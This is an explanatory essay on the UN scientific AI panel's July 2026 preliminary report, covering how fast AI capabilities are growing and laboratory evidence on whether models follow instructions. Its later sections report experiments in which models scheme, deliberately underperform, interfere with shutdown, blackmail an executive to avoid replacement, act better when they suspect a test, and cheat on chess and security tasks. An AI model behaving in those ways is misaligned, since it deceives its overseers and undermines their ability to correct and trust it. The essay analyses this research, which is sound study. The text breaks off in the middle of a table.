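# The UN scientific panel's July 2026 warning that AI is advancing faster than science and regulation

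## The warning, the panel and the report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026. The United Nations General Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 experts in February, and their report surveys existing research on artificial intelligence (AI). One of its main findings is that AI capabilities are growing faster than people's ability to measure or govern them. A full annual report is due in 2027.

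Massoud (2026) covered the release for the newspaper The National under the headline *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*. The headline combines statements from several people, who made different claims and spoke with different kinds of authority.

### Who said what on 1 July

In a section heading of its preliminary report, the Panel wrote that AI "capabilities are advancing faster than the ability to measure or govern them". In the executive summary, it wrote that the gap between improving capabilities and effective risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The Panel also wrote that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents (systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision) will not violate their instructions, and that evidence is accumulating that some already do.

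Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the Panel, put the warning more strongly in the press release that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) issued that day. He said that AI capabilities "are outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt". With evidence of deceptive AI behaviour growing, he said, science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or through malicious users. This combines two points that the Panel made separately, about the missing guarantee on instructions and the possible catastrophe from poor risk management. Bengio's statement describes the limits of current science and does not give a probability of catastrophe. At the launch press conference, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, he stressed that progress might continue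 exponentially or might stall within a month.

The other co-chair, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, told the same press conference that reporters were getting "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people from very different backgrounds had to agree on the text. According to the report's disclaimer, however, the text reflects only a "broad consensus", and no member is expected to endorse every point. The co-chairs also issued a joint message that was sharper than anything in the report's summary. Media Rights Agenda, in *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*, quoted them as saying that a competitive race is leading the world into risks "whose magnitude is grossly underestimated".

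António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, spoke before the co-chairs. He told governments "Do not wait" and "We can no longer say we did not know" (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). He then left the co-chairs to present the findings, out of respect, he said, for the Panel's independence. "Do not wait" is political advice, which the Panel's mandate does not allow it to give.

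"The UN warns" is slightly misleading shorthand. In its disclaimer, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI states that the report "does not represent the views of the United Nations", any government or any organisation a member belongs to. The UN created the Panel, appointed its members and provides its secretariat, but according to the Panel's *FAQ*, the UN does not review or approve the findings. UN publicity makes this separation harder to see. UN News' *‘The science is here’* (2026) combines the Panel's findings, the co-chairs' remarks and Guterres's appeal in one article, and *AI explained*, from the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC), is subtitled "Why the world needs to act now".

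### How the Panel came about

In 2023 Guterres convened a temporary group, the High-Level Advisory Body on AI. It finished in 2024 by proposing a scientific panel and a global forum for governments. Member states took up both ideas that September in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation annexed to a broader declaration, the Pact for the Future. Settling the details took another eleven months, and on 26 August 2025 the General Assembly adopted by consensus resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

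Under the resolution, the Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing country. The same resolution created the Global Dialogue, a yearly meeting of governments and other parties at which the Panel presents its report. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

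The General Assembly asked for assessments that are "policy-relevant but non‑prescriptive" and that synthesise existing research. The Panel therefore runs no experiments, and its findings are only as good as the studies it cites. It is also not meant to make recommendations. When an Al Jazeera reporter asked why it had not proposed an international body to examine new models before release, Bengio replied that recommending was not its role. He later added that policy advice would politicise the work and "pollute" the Panel's ability to provide evidence. But the Panel also wrote that AI agents are a change that "demands action", and that "legal incentives are needed" for companies to develop safer systems. The second statement reads as a recommendation, though a very general one.

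Military AI is outside the mandate. In the UN General Assembly's draft of June 2025, the resolution "focuses on" the non-military domain. Negotiators tightened this in the July draft, under which the resolution and all activities of the Panel and the Global Dialogue "are limited to" that domain, and the final text kept the phrase. The preliminary report therefore does not cover autonomous weapons or the military side of chemical and biological misuse. This omission does not mean that the Panel judged those risks to be small.

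An open call in the autumn of 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The UN's telecommunication agency (ITU), cultural agency (UNESCO) and digital office reviewed them, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Guterres then recommended 40 names to the General Assembly. The United States, whose companies build many of the strongest models, asked for a recorded vote, and its representative called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed the 40 by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

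The Panel first met on 3 March in New York, where its members elected Bengio and Ressa as co-chairs (Oweke, *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Council on Foreign Relations). Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal, a winner of the 2018 Turing Award (computer science's highest prize) and co-president of the non-profit LawZero. Ressa co-founded the news site Rappler and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. The Panel's 19 women and 21 men come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. Most hold university posts, but the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* page also lists researchers from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce. Outsiders have questioned the Panel's independence on other grounds too. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026)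 reported links to donors who had financed AI companies.

### What is in the preliminary report

The report is about 60 pages long. It has a short chapter on why AI differs from earlier technologies, then eight general findings, findings in seven domains (AI science, social applications, the economy, security and the environment, human rights and democracy, culture and child safety, and governance), and last a chapter on gaps. The Panel promises to weigh the data "without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism". Among the benefits, it cites AlphaFold, an AI system that has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and a programme in India that has screened over 600,000 people for a diabetic eye disease. It adds that the gains in medicine came where clinics and follow-up care already existed. Some of the risks are present harms, such as AI-generated sexual abuse images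 of children, AI-assisted cyberattacks, and flattering chatbots that the Panel links to documented deaths. Others, like losing control of highly autonomous systems, are mostly in the future. Judging by the headings, the report emphasises problems more than benefits, since only one of the eight general findings is mainly about how to obtain benefits. The Panel lists seven areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including jobs, productivity and whether governance works. It says policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", in which proof may arrive too late to act on.

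### The technology in question

The Panel describes AI systems as machine systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions, with varying degrees of autonomy. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected that this leaves out the people who develop and train the systems, and that policies built on the report will leave them out too. The objection has some force here, because "AI is advancing" is shorthand for companies building and releasing stronger models, which they could do faster or slower.

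Most of the report concerns general-purpose models, which can perform or adapt to a wide variety of tasks. A developer first trains such a model on vast amounts of human text, images and code, typically by having it repeatedly predict the next fragment. Training adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine how it responds. Developers don't program the model's abilities directly, so they have to test it to find out what it can do. A task-specific system, such as one that only reads retinal photographs, can be checked against a defined job, and the Panel considers such systems easier to govern where the stakes are high.

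Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so which models qualify keeps changing. Few organisations can build one. The Panel cites figures from Stanford's AI Index showing that in 2025, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models, those in China 35 and those in the rest of the world 13. Private companies accounted for 91% of the total. Firms therefore make most of the decisions about safeguards and about when a model is fit for release.

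A chatbot answers and then waits for the next prompt, while an AI agent takes a goal, plans the steps and carries them out with tools. It can browse the web, run code, operate a whole computer or direct other agents. The same underlying model may do both jobs, but an agent's mistake can have effects before any person has looked at it, and the Panel treats the shift from chatbots to agents as a step change for governance.

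Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks. Humanity's Last Exam, one of the benchmarks the Panel relies on, has 2,500 questions designed to be hard for general-purpose models. Benchmark scores are easy to obtain and to plot over time. They measure performance on the benchmark's tasks under test conditions, but do not establish how well a model performs in ordinary use.

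Some developers release open-weight models, publishing the weights so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the model. A fully open-source model comes with more, such as the training data. Outsiders can use a proprietary model only through the company's own service. With an open-weight model, a hospital or ministry can keep sensitive data on its own systems, and no supplier can cut off access. However, others can remove the safeguards, and the developer can neither monitor use nor recall the model. The Panel rates the developer's ability to limit misuse as "almost none" for open-weight models and "maximum but currently insufficient" for proprietary ones.

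Computing power, or compute, is the capacity of the specialised chips that AI runs on. Developers need it both to train models and to run them. Many recent models give better answers by using more of it to work through a problem first. In 2025, 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters was in the United States, 15% was in China and 10% was elsewhere. Most governments therefore depend on systems that they could not build and, in the Panel's view, cannot properly inspect.

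### Three claims

The warning combines three claims, which need different kinds of evidence:

- AI capabilities are growing fast. Benchmark scores bear on this, as does the length of the tasks that agents can complete. The Panel's figures run to May 2026, which Ressa said already felt like a while ago.
- Scientific understanding lags behind. This covers both measuring what a model can do and predicting or controlling what it will do. Someone could solve the first problem and still be stuck on the second.
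- Regulation lags behind. Here the relevant evidence is which rules exist, when they take effect, whether anyone can enforce them and whether they work.

The Panel does not support the three equally well. The six difficulties it lists under its heading about measuring and governing AI are all about testing. Its case on regulation is scattered over other sections, where the Panel counts more than 40 types of governance instrument (laws, technical standards, company commitments and so on) and finds that they are fragmented and rarely measure real-world effectiveness. Yet it also names the effectiveness of those instruments as one of its seven evidence gaps, which makes it difficult to say how far behind the existing rules are.

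"Faster than" is also a loose comparison. Capability is measured in test scores or hours of work, and regulation in statutes, staff and inspections, so the two have no common scale. People can check more specific claims, such as whether models reach top scores on new tests before researchers can build replacements, or whether a law written for chatbots still fits agents by the time it applies. Regulation may also lag for reasons other than the speed of AI progress. The United States voted against the Panel because it did not want the UN involved in governing AI, and slower technical progress might not have changed that vote.

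## Measurements of how fast AI is improving

The claim that capabilities are growing fast is the easiest of the three to check, because outside groups publish the measurements behind it. The Panel relies mainly on METR's time horizon, which measures an AI agent's ability in human working time, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 benchmarks into one scale. The Panel also quotes the top scores on three individual benchmarks.

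### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant for real work. Its researchers rate each task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, then look for the length at which AI agents start to fail.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is based on over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can score the result. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Where it has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate. METR then gives an AI model a set of tools, runs it six times on every task and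 checks the runs for cheating.

The last step is to fit a curve of success against task length. For a task that takes people a time t, the model's predicted chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

METR finds the values of h and b that best match the model's results. When t equals h, P is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. It also determines the 80% horizon, the shorter length at which the model should succeed four times in five. The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if b is 1, and a tenth if b is 0.6.

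GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. This figure measures task difficulty, though people often misread it as how long GPT-5 can work alone. When agents succeed, they typically finish several times faster than people. GPT-5's success rate also varied among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human professionals were new to each task, so a two-hour task is roughly what a new hire could do in two hours. Someone who knew the project would be faster.

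METR's first paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) added that the pace had possibly increased to a doubling every four months in 2024. The Panel's "four to seven months" matches these two figures, which describe different periods rather than a margin of error, with the faster pace being the more recent.

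The estimated rate of improvement depends heavily on the period measured. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the trend with a larger set of tasks and got a doubling time of 4.3 months for models released since 2023, or 89 days when it counted only those released since 2024. The Panel's chart shows a doubling time of 6.6 months before October 2024 and 4.6 months after, which the Panel labels "almost 50% faster". Epoch AI, the research institute whose chart the Panel adapted, gives the acceleration as 40%. The two doubling times work out at 43%, so the Panel's label slightly overstates the change.

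*WeirdML Time Horizons* provides some outside support for this pace. It applied the same idea to a separate set of machine-learning problems and found a doubling time of 4.8 months, with a 95% interval from 3.8 to 5.8. But it gave GPT-5 a horizon of 14.5 hours, over six times METR's figure, and it relied on a language model's rough estimates of how long the tasks would take humans. Because the two projects found similar rates of improvement but very different horizons, a horizon in hours means little without the task set it came from.

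### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark can measure progress for only a limited time, since early models fail almost everything on it and later ones pass almost everything. Epoch AI therefore links 41 benchmarks using models that have been tested on more than one of them. If several models have been tested on both an easy benchmark and a hard one, Epoch AI can use their scores to estimate how much harder the second is. It can then place a new model tested only on the hard benchmark on the same scale as an old model tested only on the easy one.

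Before combining the scores, Epoch AI adjusts them so that random guessing counts as zero, and corrects for benchmarks with a known share of faulty questions. Epoch AI then assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the benchmark's slope, which controls how sharply the benchmark separates models of similar capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Fitting all the scores together gives estimates of C for every model, and of D and a for every benchmark. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and is similar to how exam boards handle questions of differing difficulty.

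The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet (an Anthropic model from June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which fixes the scale for all other scores, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a model that scores 50% would score about 82% after gaining 15 points on the index.

The Panel reports that the best score rose by 15.3 points a year after April 2024, compared with 8.1 before. This matches Epoch AI's finding of a 90% acceleration. Epoch AI adds that the change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts. In a later analysis, Epoch AI split the data by type of model instead of by date. The best scores have risen by 14 points a year since the first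 reasoning models of September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that ability. So progress seems to have sped up once and then held steady at the faster rate, at least up to the summer of 2026, rather than continuing to accelerate.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that graphs of AI progress have no good vertical axis, which is a problem for any statement about how fast AI is improving. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, but nobody has shown that one point on a benchmark or index is the same amount of improvement everywhere on its scale. "Nearly twice as fast" is true of the index, but a different, equally reasonable scale could give another ratio.

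Time horizons have the same weakness. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) shows this with METR's own data on 228 tasks and 26 models. For AI, 2-minute tasks and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If anything, this weakens the sceptics' case, because the recent doublings all lie above half an hour and so probably represent more improvement than some of the earlier ones did.

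### The three headline benchmarks

The Panel says that top scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Top scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95%, and those on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The Panel adapted its chart of these scores from Epoch AI's benchmark data.

Two of the starting scores need adjusting. GPQA offers four answers per question, so a model that guesses gets about 25%. With guessing counted as zero, the rise is from about 15% to 93%, which is even steeper than the Panel's version. The adjustment for FrontierMath makes the rise less steep. Epoch AI puts the error rate in the first version of the benchmark at 43%. A model could hardly score 88% on a test with that many faulty problems, so the Panel's two figures probably come from different versions.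 If 43% of the problems were unanswerable, a model that scored 19% solved about a third of the sound ones. The improvement in little more than a year would still be very large.

These numbers are good evidence that models got much better at hard exam questions. It is hard to infer how fast they are improving, because scores can't go above 100% and tests differ in difficulty. Scores can also overstate a model's ability if the answers have leaked into its training data.

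### What the trends can and cannot support

The Panel writes that if the rate of improvement continues, agents "will soon complete tasks" that take programmers days or weeks. How soon depends on the doubling time. Going from 8-hour tasks (a working day) to 40-hour tasks (a working week) is a fivefold increase, or about 2.3 doublings. That would take about 9 months if the doubling time is four months, and about 16 months if it is seven. Going from 8-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month, about 167 hours, would take about 18 months at the faster rate and 31 at the slower one.

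Errors in the current level have a limited effect on the forecast. Human completion times are noisy, and METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting for this could cut the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, though it could not rule out anything from no cut to a 60% cut. A 30% cut is half a doubling, so it would delay every milestone by two months at the fast rate. A 60% cut would delay them by about five. The forecast is much more sensitive to whether the doubling continues, which a fitted curve cannot establish.

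In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its measurements, it warned that results above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The preliminary report came out less than two months later, so the "days or weeks" it cited were beyond what METR could then measure with confidence.

Cheating can also make a model's horizon difficult to estimate. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts.

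The 50% threshold is also low for practical use, since few employers would accept an assistant who fails half the time. The 80% horizon is always shorter. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects the trend at higher reliability to be similar, since the 50% and 80% trends are similar. That is reasonable, but even if the horizons double at a similar rate, the one at higher reliability will remain much shorter.

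The largest gap is between METR's tasks and work in general. The Panel correctly wrote of "certain software tasks" in the text of its summary, but under its chart it wrote that METR measures the "complexity" of software and research tasks. News reports have turned this into a doubling of "task complexity" in general. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) went further and said that AI gets "twice as good" roughly every seven months, which no one has measured. A model with twice the horizon can do tasks in a few technical fields that take a person twice as long, at the same success rate.

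METR itself found similar exponential trends in other domains but very different time horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Its agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when METR judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* complains that people share the chart as a sign that models may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. The measurements alone don't support that conclusion.

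### Did the pace hold after the report?

It did, and by both main measures it seems to have quickened.

On 20 November, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It had added more open-ended tasks and much longer ones, which the old suite badly needed. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the time horizon, the length of tasks AI can finish measured by how long they take a person, now doubles about every 3.6 months. It also reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

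An older figure provides a check. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) quotes a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Going from that to 40 hours took three doublings in at most a year, or one every four months or less. The comparison is rough because the task set changed in between. Still, a model has now reached the 40-hour horizon that was a forecast in the worked example.

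Early in the year, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicted that the fast pace would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. The argument was that developers had been rapidly raising the share of computing power they used for reinforcement learning, and could not keep doing so once that share was large. A tenfold increase per year is the same as a doubling every 3.6 months, so METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet, though the prediction covers another year.

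The Epoch index shows a similar pattern. The best score in Epoch AI's data was 153 in November 2025 and 162.5 in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) reports that it scored 174. The best score therefore rose 21 points in a year, compared with 15.3 in the Panel's chart, and more than half of the gain came in the last five months. Individual scores have a margin of error of about three points either way, which is too small to explain the jump, but a few months of data are weak evidence of a trend.

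Models do less well on work that a program cannot mark. METR's November update included a task in which models had to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff did not find one of the designs useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving at designing evaluations, where METR rated newer models "borderline above the bar" and those of a year earlier "clearly below" it.

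A test at Epoch AI supports the same conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the institute's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard the institute expects of an employee.

One likely reason is that training by reinforcement learning needs a quick and reliable signal of success. Code and mathematics provide one, but a choice between research directions may take months to prove right or wrong. Benchmarks need the same kind of signal, so they tend to measure the work that developers can most easily train models to do. The charts therefore probably overstate progress across work as a whole, even if the measured progress is real.

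### AI's part in AI research

The Panel says progress might speed up further because developers increasingly use AI to build AI. If better models help researchers work faster, each new generation of models could take less time to build than the last. Whether that happens depends on how much of the work AI can take over and whether something else, such as computing power, limits the pace.

The Panel's first piece of evidence is RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems that METR published in 2024. The Panel writes that agents outperform human researchers "on tasks taking up to two hours", with lower success on eight-hour tasks. This is slightly off, because two and eight hours were time limits on the same seven problems. Agents beat experts when both had two hours, but the experts did slightly better when both had eight because they made better use of the extra time. As the Panel notes,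 models have improved since, so the result is a minimum for what agents can do now.

The Panel's second piece of evidence is that AI developers "are reportedly using AI to generate 75% of their new code". The Panel names no company, so readers can't tell whether the figure describes one firm or several, or who measured it. Even with those details, the figure would be a weak measure of research speed, because people can still decide what to build when a model writes most of the code, and the extra code may be worth little.

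Two reports from OpenAI are more useful. In the first, *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), the company said that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of human labour. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had still needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. Experiments per researcher had reached a record, but the company's computing power had also grown significantly, and OpenAI did not expect overall progress to keep up with such figures.

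The second, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) of 18 November, has the subtitle "The jagged frontier". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports its main estimates:

| Type of task | Completed without human help, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

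Success rates also varied a lot by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

The agents improved quickly in seven months, but they remain far below what METR's chart might suggest. A METR-style curve through the two October figures crosses 50% at a little over two hours and 80% at about a quarter of an hour. This two-point calculation is crude, but it agrees fairly well with Naam (2026), *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam compared OpenAI's data, and similar data from Google, with 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements and the Epoch index. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

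Some of that gap arises because people have completed most of METR's tasks, while a researcher at OpenAI may give an agent a task that is vague or impossible to finish as stated. Naam also mainly disputes the extrapolation, not METR's measurements. But the internal data better reflect what agents do in practice, and they favour Naam's more modest view of current abilities. In the same data, the success rate on tasks of four to eight hours nearly tripled between March and October, so they don't show that progress is slow.

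The strongest evidence that AI is already speeding up AI development concerns Anthropic, and outsiders cannot check most of it. METR spent months examining the company from the inside. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explains most of the increase. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The recent jump in the Epoch index is consistent with a doubled pace but does not establish the cause.

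In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a METR employee's personal reading of the assessment, Cotra (2026) works out what would follow if the acceleration compounds. What Cotra calls the "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. That would require much more than a doubled pace today. Each improvement would have to keep producing the next at least as quickly, even as the parts of research that AI does badly make up a growing share of the remaining work. In its September report, OpenAI names computing power and those parts of research as the likely bottlenecks. According to Mowshowitz, METR has found no bottleneck at Anthropic so far, which makes the scenario harder to dismiss but is far from confirming it.

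Direct experiments are only beginning. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released four months later. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot tested a single task with an easily measured result, the kind on which models do best, and a whole research programme would presumably gain less. METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5.2, the version of Fable 5.2 that Anthropic offers to approved organisations, was a substantial step up on verifiable tasks. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, but was uncertain.

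## Laboratory experiments on whether AI follows instructions

The Panel wrote that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will do what people tell them to do, and that AI systems in laboratories have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. The executive summary gives no sources for either statement. The body of the report does, but two of the most important sources are too old to support what the Panel wrote.

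The Panel cites *AI deception*, a 2024 review by Park and colleagues, for its statement that deception is "increasingly observed in practice". It also relies on this review for the statement that models lie and cheat to avoid shutdown, although the main shutdown experiments came later. The Panel cites *Corrigibility* (Soares and colleagues, 2015) for the lack of reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems. *Corrigibility* is a theoretical paper about designing an idealised agent that would accept correction and shutdown, and none of the designs it examined met all its requirements. It predates today's language models, so it can't show what control methods developers have in 2026. The Panel also cites a March 2026 brief on AI deception from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, but for a point about international coordination.

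Newer experiments support most of these claims better than the Panel's citations do. The main exception is the motive the Panel gives for resisting shutdown.

### Deception

Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI models pursue hidden goals, ran some of the best-known tests of deception. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke and colleagues gave each model a goal, then let it discover while working that the people in charge wanted something else. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all schemed, meaning that they covertly pursued the original goal, in at least one of six set-ups. Once OpenAI's o1 had schemed, it kept up the deception in more than 85% of follow-up questions.

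The Panel wrote that models could "autonomously choose" to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities, but it cited a study in which researchers had prompted or trained them to do so. Apollo's experiment supplies the missing evidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet deliberately gave wrong answers on an arithmetic test, without being told to, after reading that a high score would lead its developers to remove the skill.

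These results show that models can deceive people without being told to, but they give little idea of how often this happens, because the researchers designed every scenario to make deception advantageous.

### Shutdown

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of the non-profit Palisade Research ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models for *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). They gave each model a series of simple problems to solve on a computer and warned it partway through that the computer would shut down before it could finish. Several models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, sometimes interfered with the shutdown. In the worst case, a model did so in 97% of runs despite explicit instructions not to.

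Models have violated an instruction to allow shutdown, which matters to anyone who needs to stop them, whatever the motive. It is much less clear that they did so *to avoid* shutdown. Shutting down would have stopped them from completing the task, and the results varied a lot with the wording and placement of the instruction. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated an earlier version of the experiment but told the models that allowing shutdown took priority over finishing the problems. The resistance disappeared, which suggests that the models were handling a conflict between two instructions badly rather than trying to survive.

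An Anthropic experiment tested behaviour closer to self-preservation. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues put 16 models in charge of email at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Instructions forbidding such behaviour reduced it but did not eliminate it. However, the scenario left the models few other ways to prevent the replacement, and Anthropic said it knew of no such case in real use.

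### Evaluation awareness

The Panel also wrote that models may understand when someone is testing them, citing *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). For that paper, Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. They scored each model by how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and humans scored 0.92. Both people and models did better on agent tasks than on chats.

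A model that can recognise a test when asked may not behave differently during one. In the blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 sometimes wrote down whether it thought the situation was real. It used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that models behave better when they think someone is checking. That possibility makes good results on safety tests harder to trust.

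### Telling models not to cheat

To test for cheating, researchers can set a task without an invented plot and check whether the model solved it or took an illegitimate shortcut. Palisade told models to win at chess against an engine that was far too strong for them. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 tampered with the game in 88% of its runs, and the older o1-preview tried to in 36%. Because the instruction was only to win, this was a failure to do what people meant rather than plain disobedience.

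*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) directly tested whether AI models disobey instructions. The security company Dreadnode gave 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. With no rule against cheating, models cheated in 33.0% of runs, and cheating accounted for 37.1% of all passes. When the instructions included a list of prohibited behaviours and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate fell to 8.5%.

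The instructions removed about three quarters of the cheating, though Kouremetis presents the result as a failure of instructions. Under the strictest wording, eight of the 22 models still cheated on tasks they passed. In four models, a rule against cheating seemed to increase it, but each model attempted each task only once per set of instructions, so a few runs could account for that result. The study clearly establishes that an explicit prohibition greatly reduces cheating but does not always prevent it.

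*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which Britain's AI Security Institute published in July 2026, similarly found that every model it examined in the institute's cybersecurity tests tried to cheat some of the time. A configuration error made one task impossible, and the model working on it kept trying until it set off a security alert by attempting to reach the institute's own systems. The attempt did no damage.

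When asked afterwards, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. The Panel calls chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) a promising way to detect hidden behaviour, as long as it is faithful and legible. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their chain of thought. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which tests agents on tasks with tools, found an explicit rationale in 72% of cheating episodes. Reading the reasoning should therefore catch a good deal of cheating but miss some.

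The broadest recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its cheating test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. The table combines the tracker's rates with those that InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reported for Claude Fable 5.2, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

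| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
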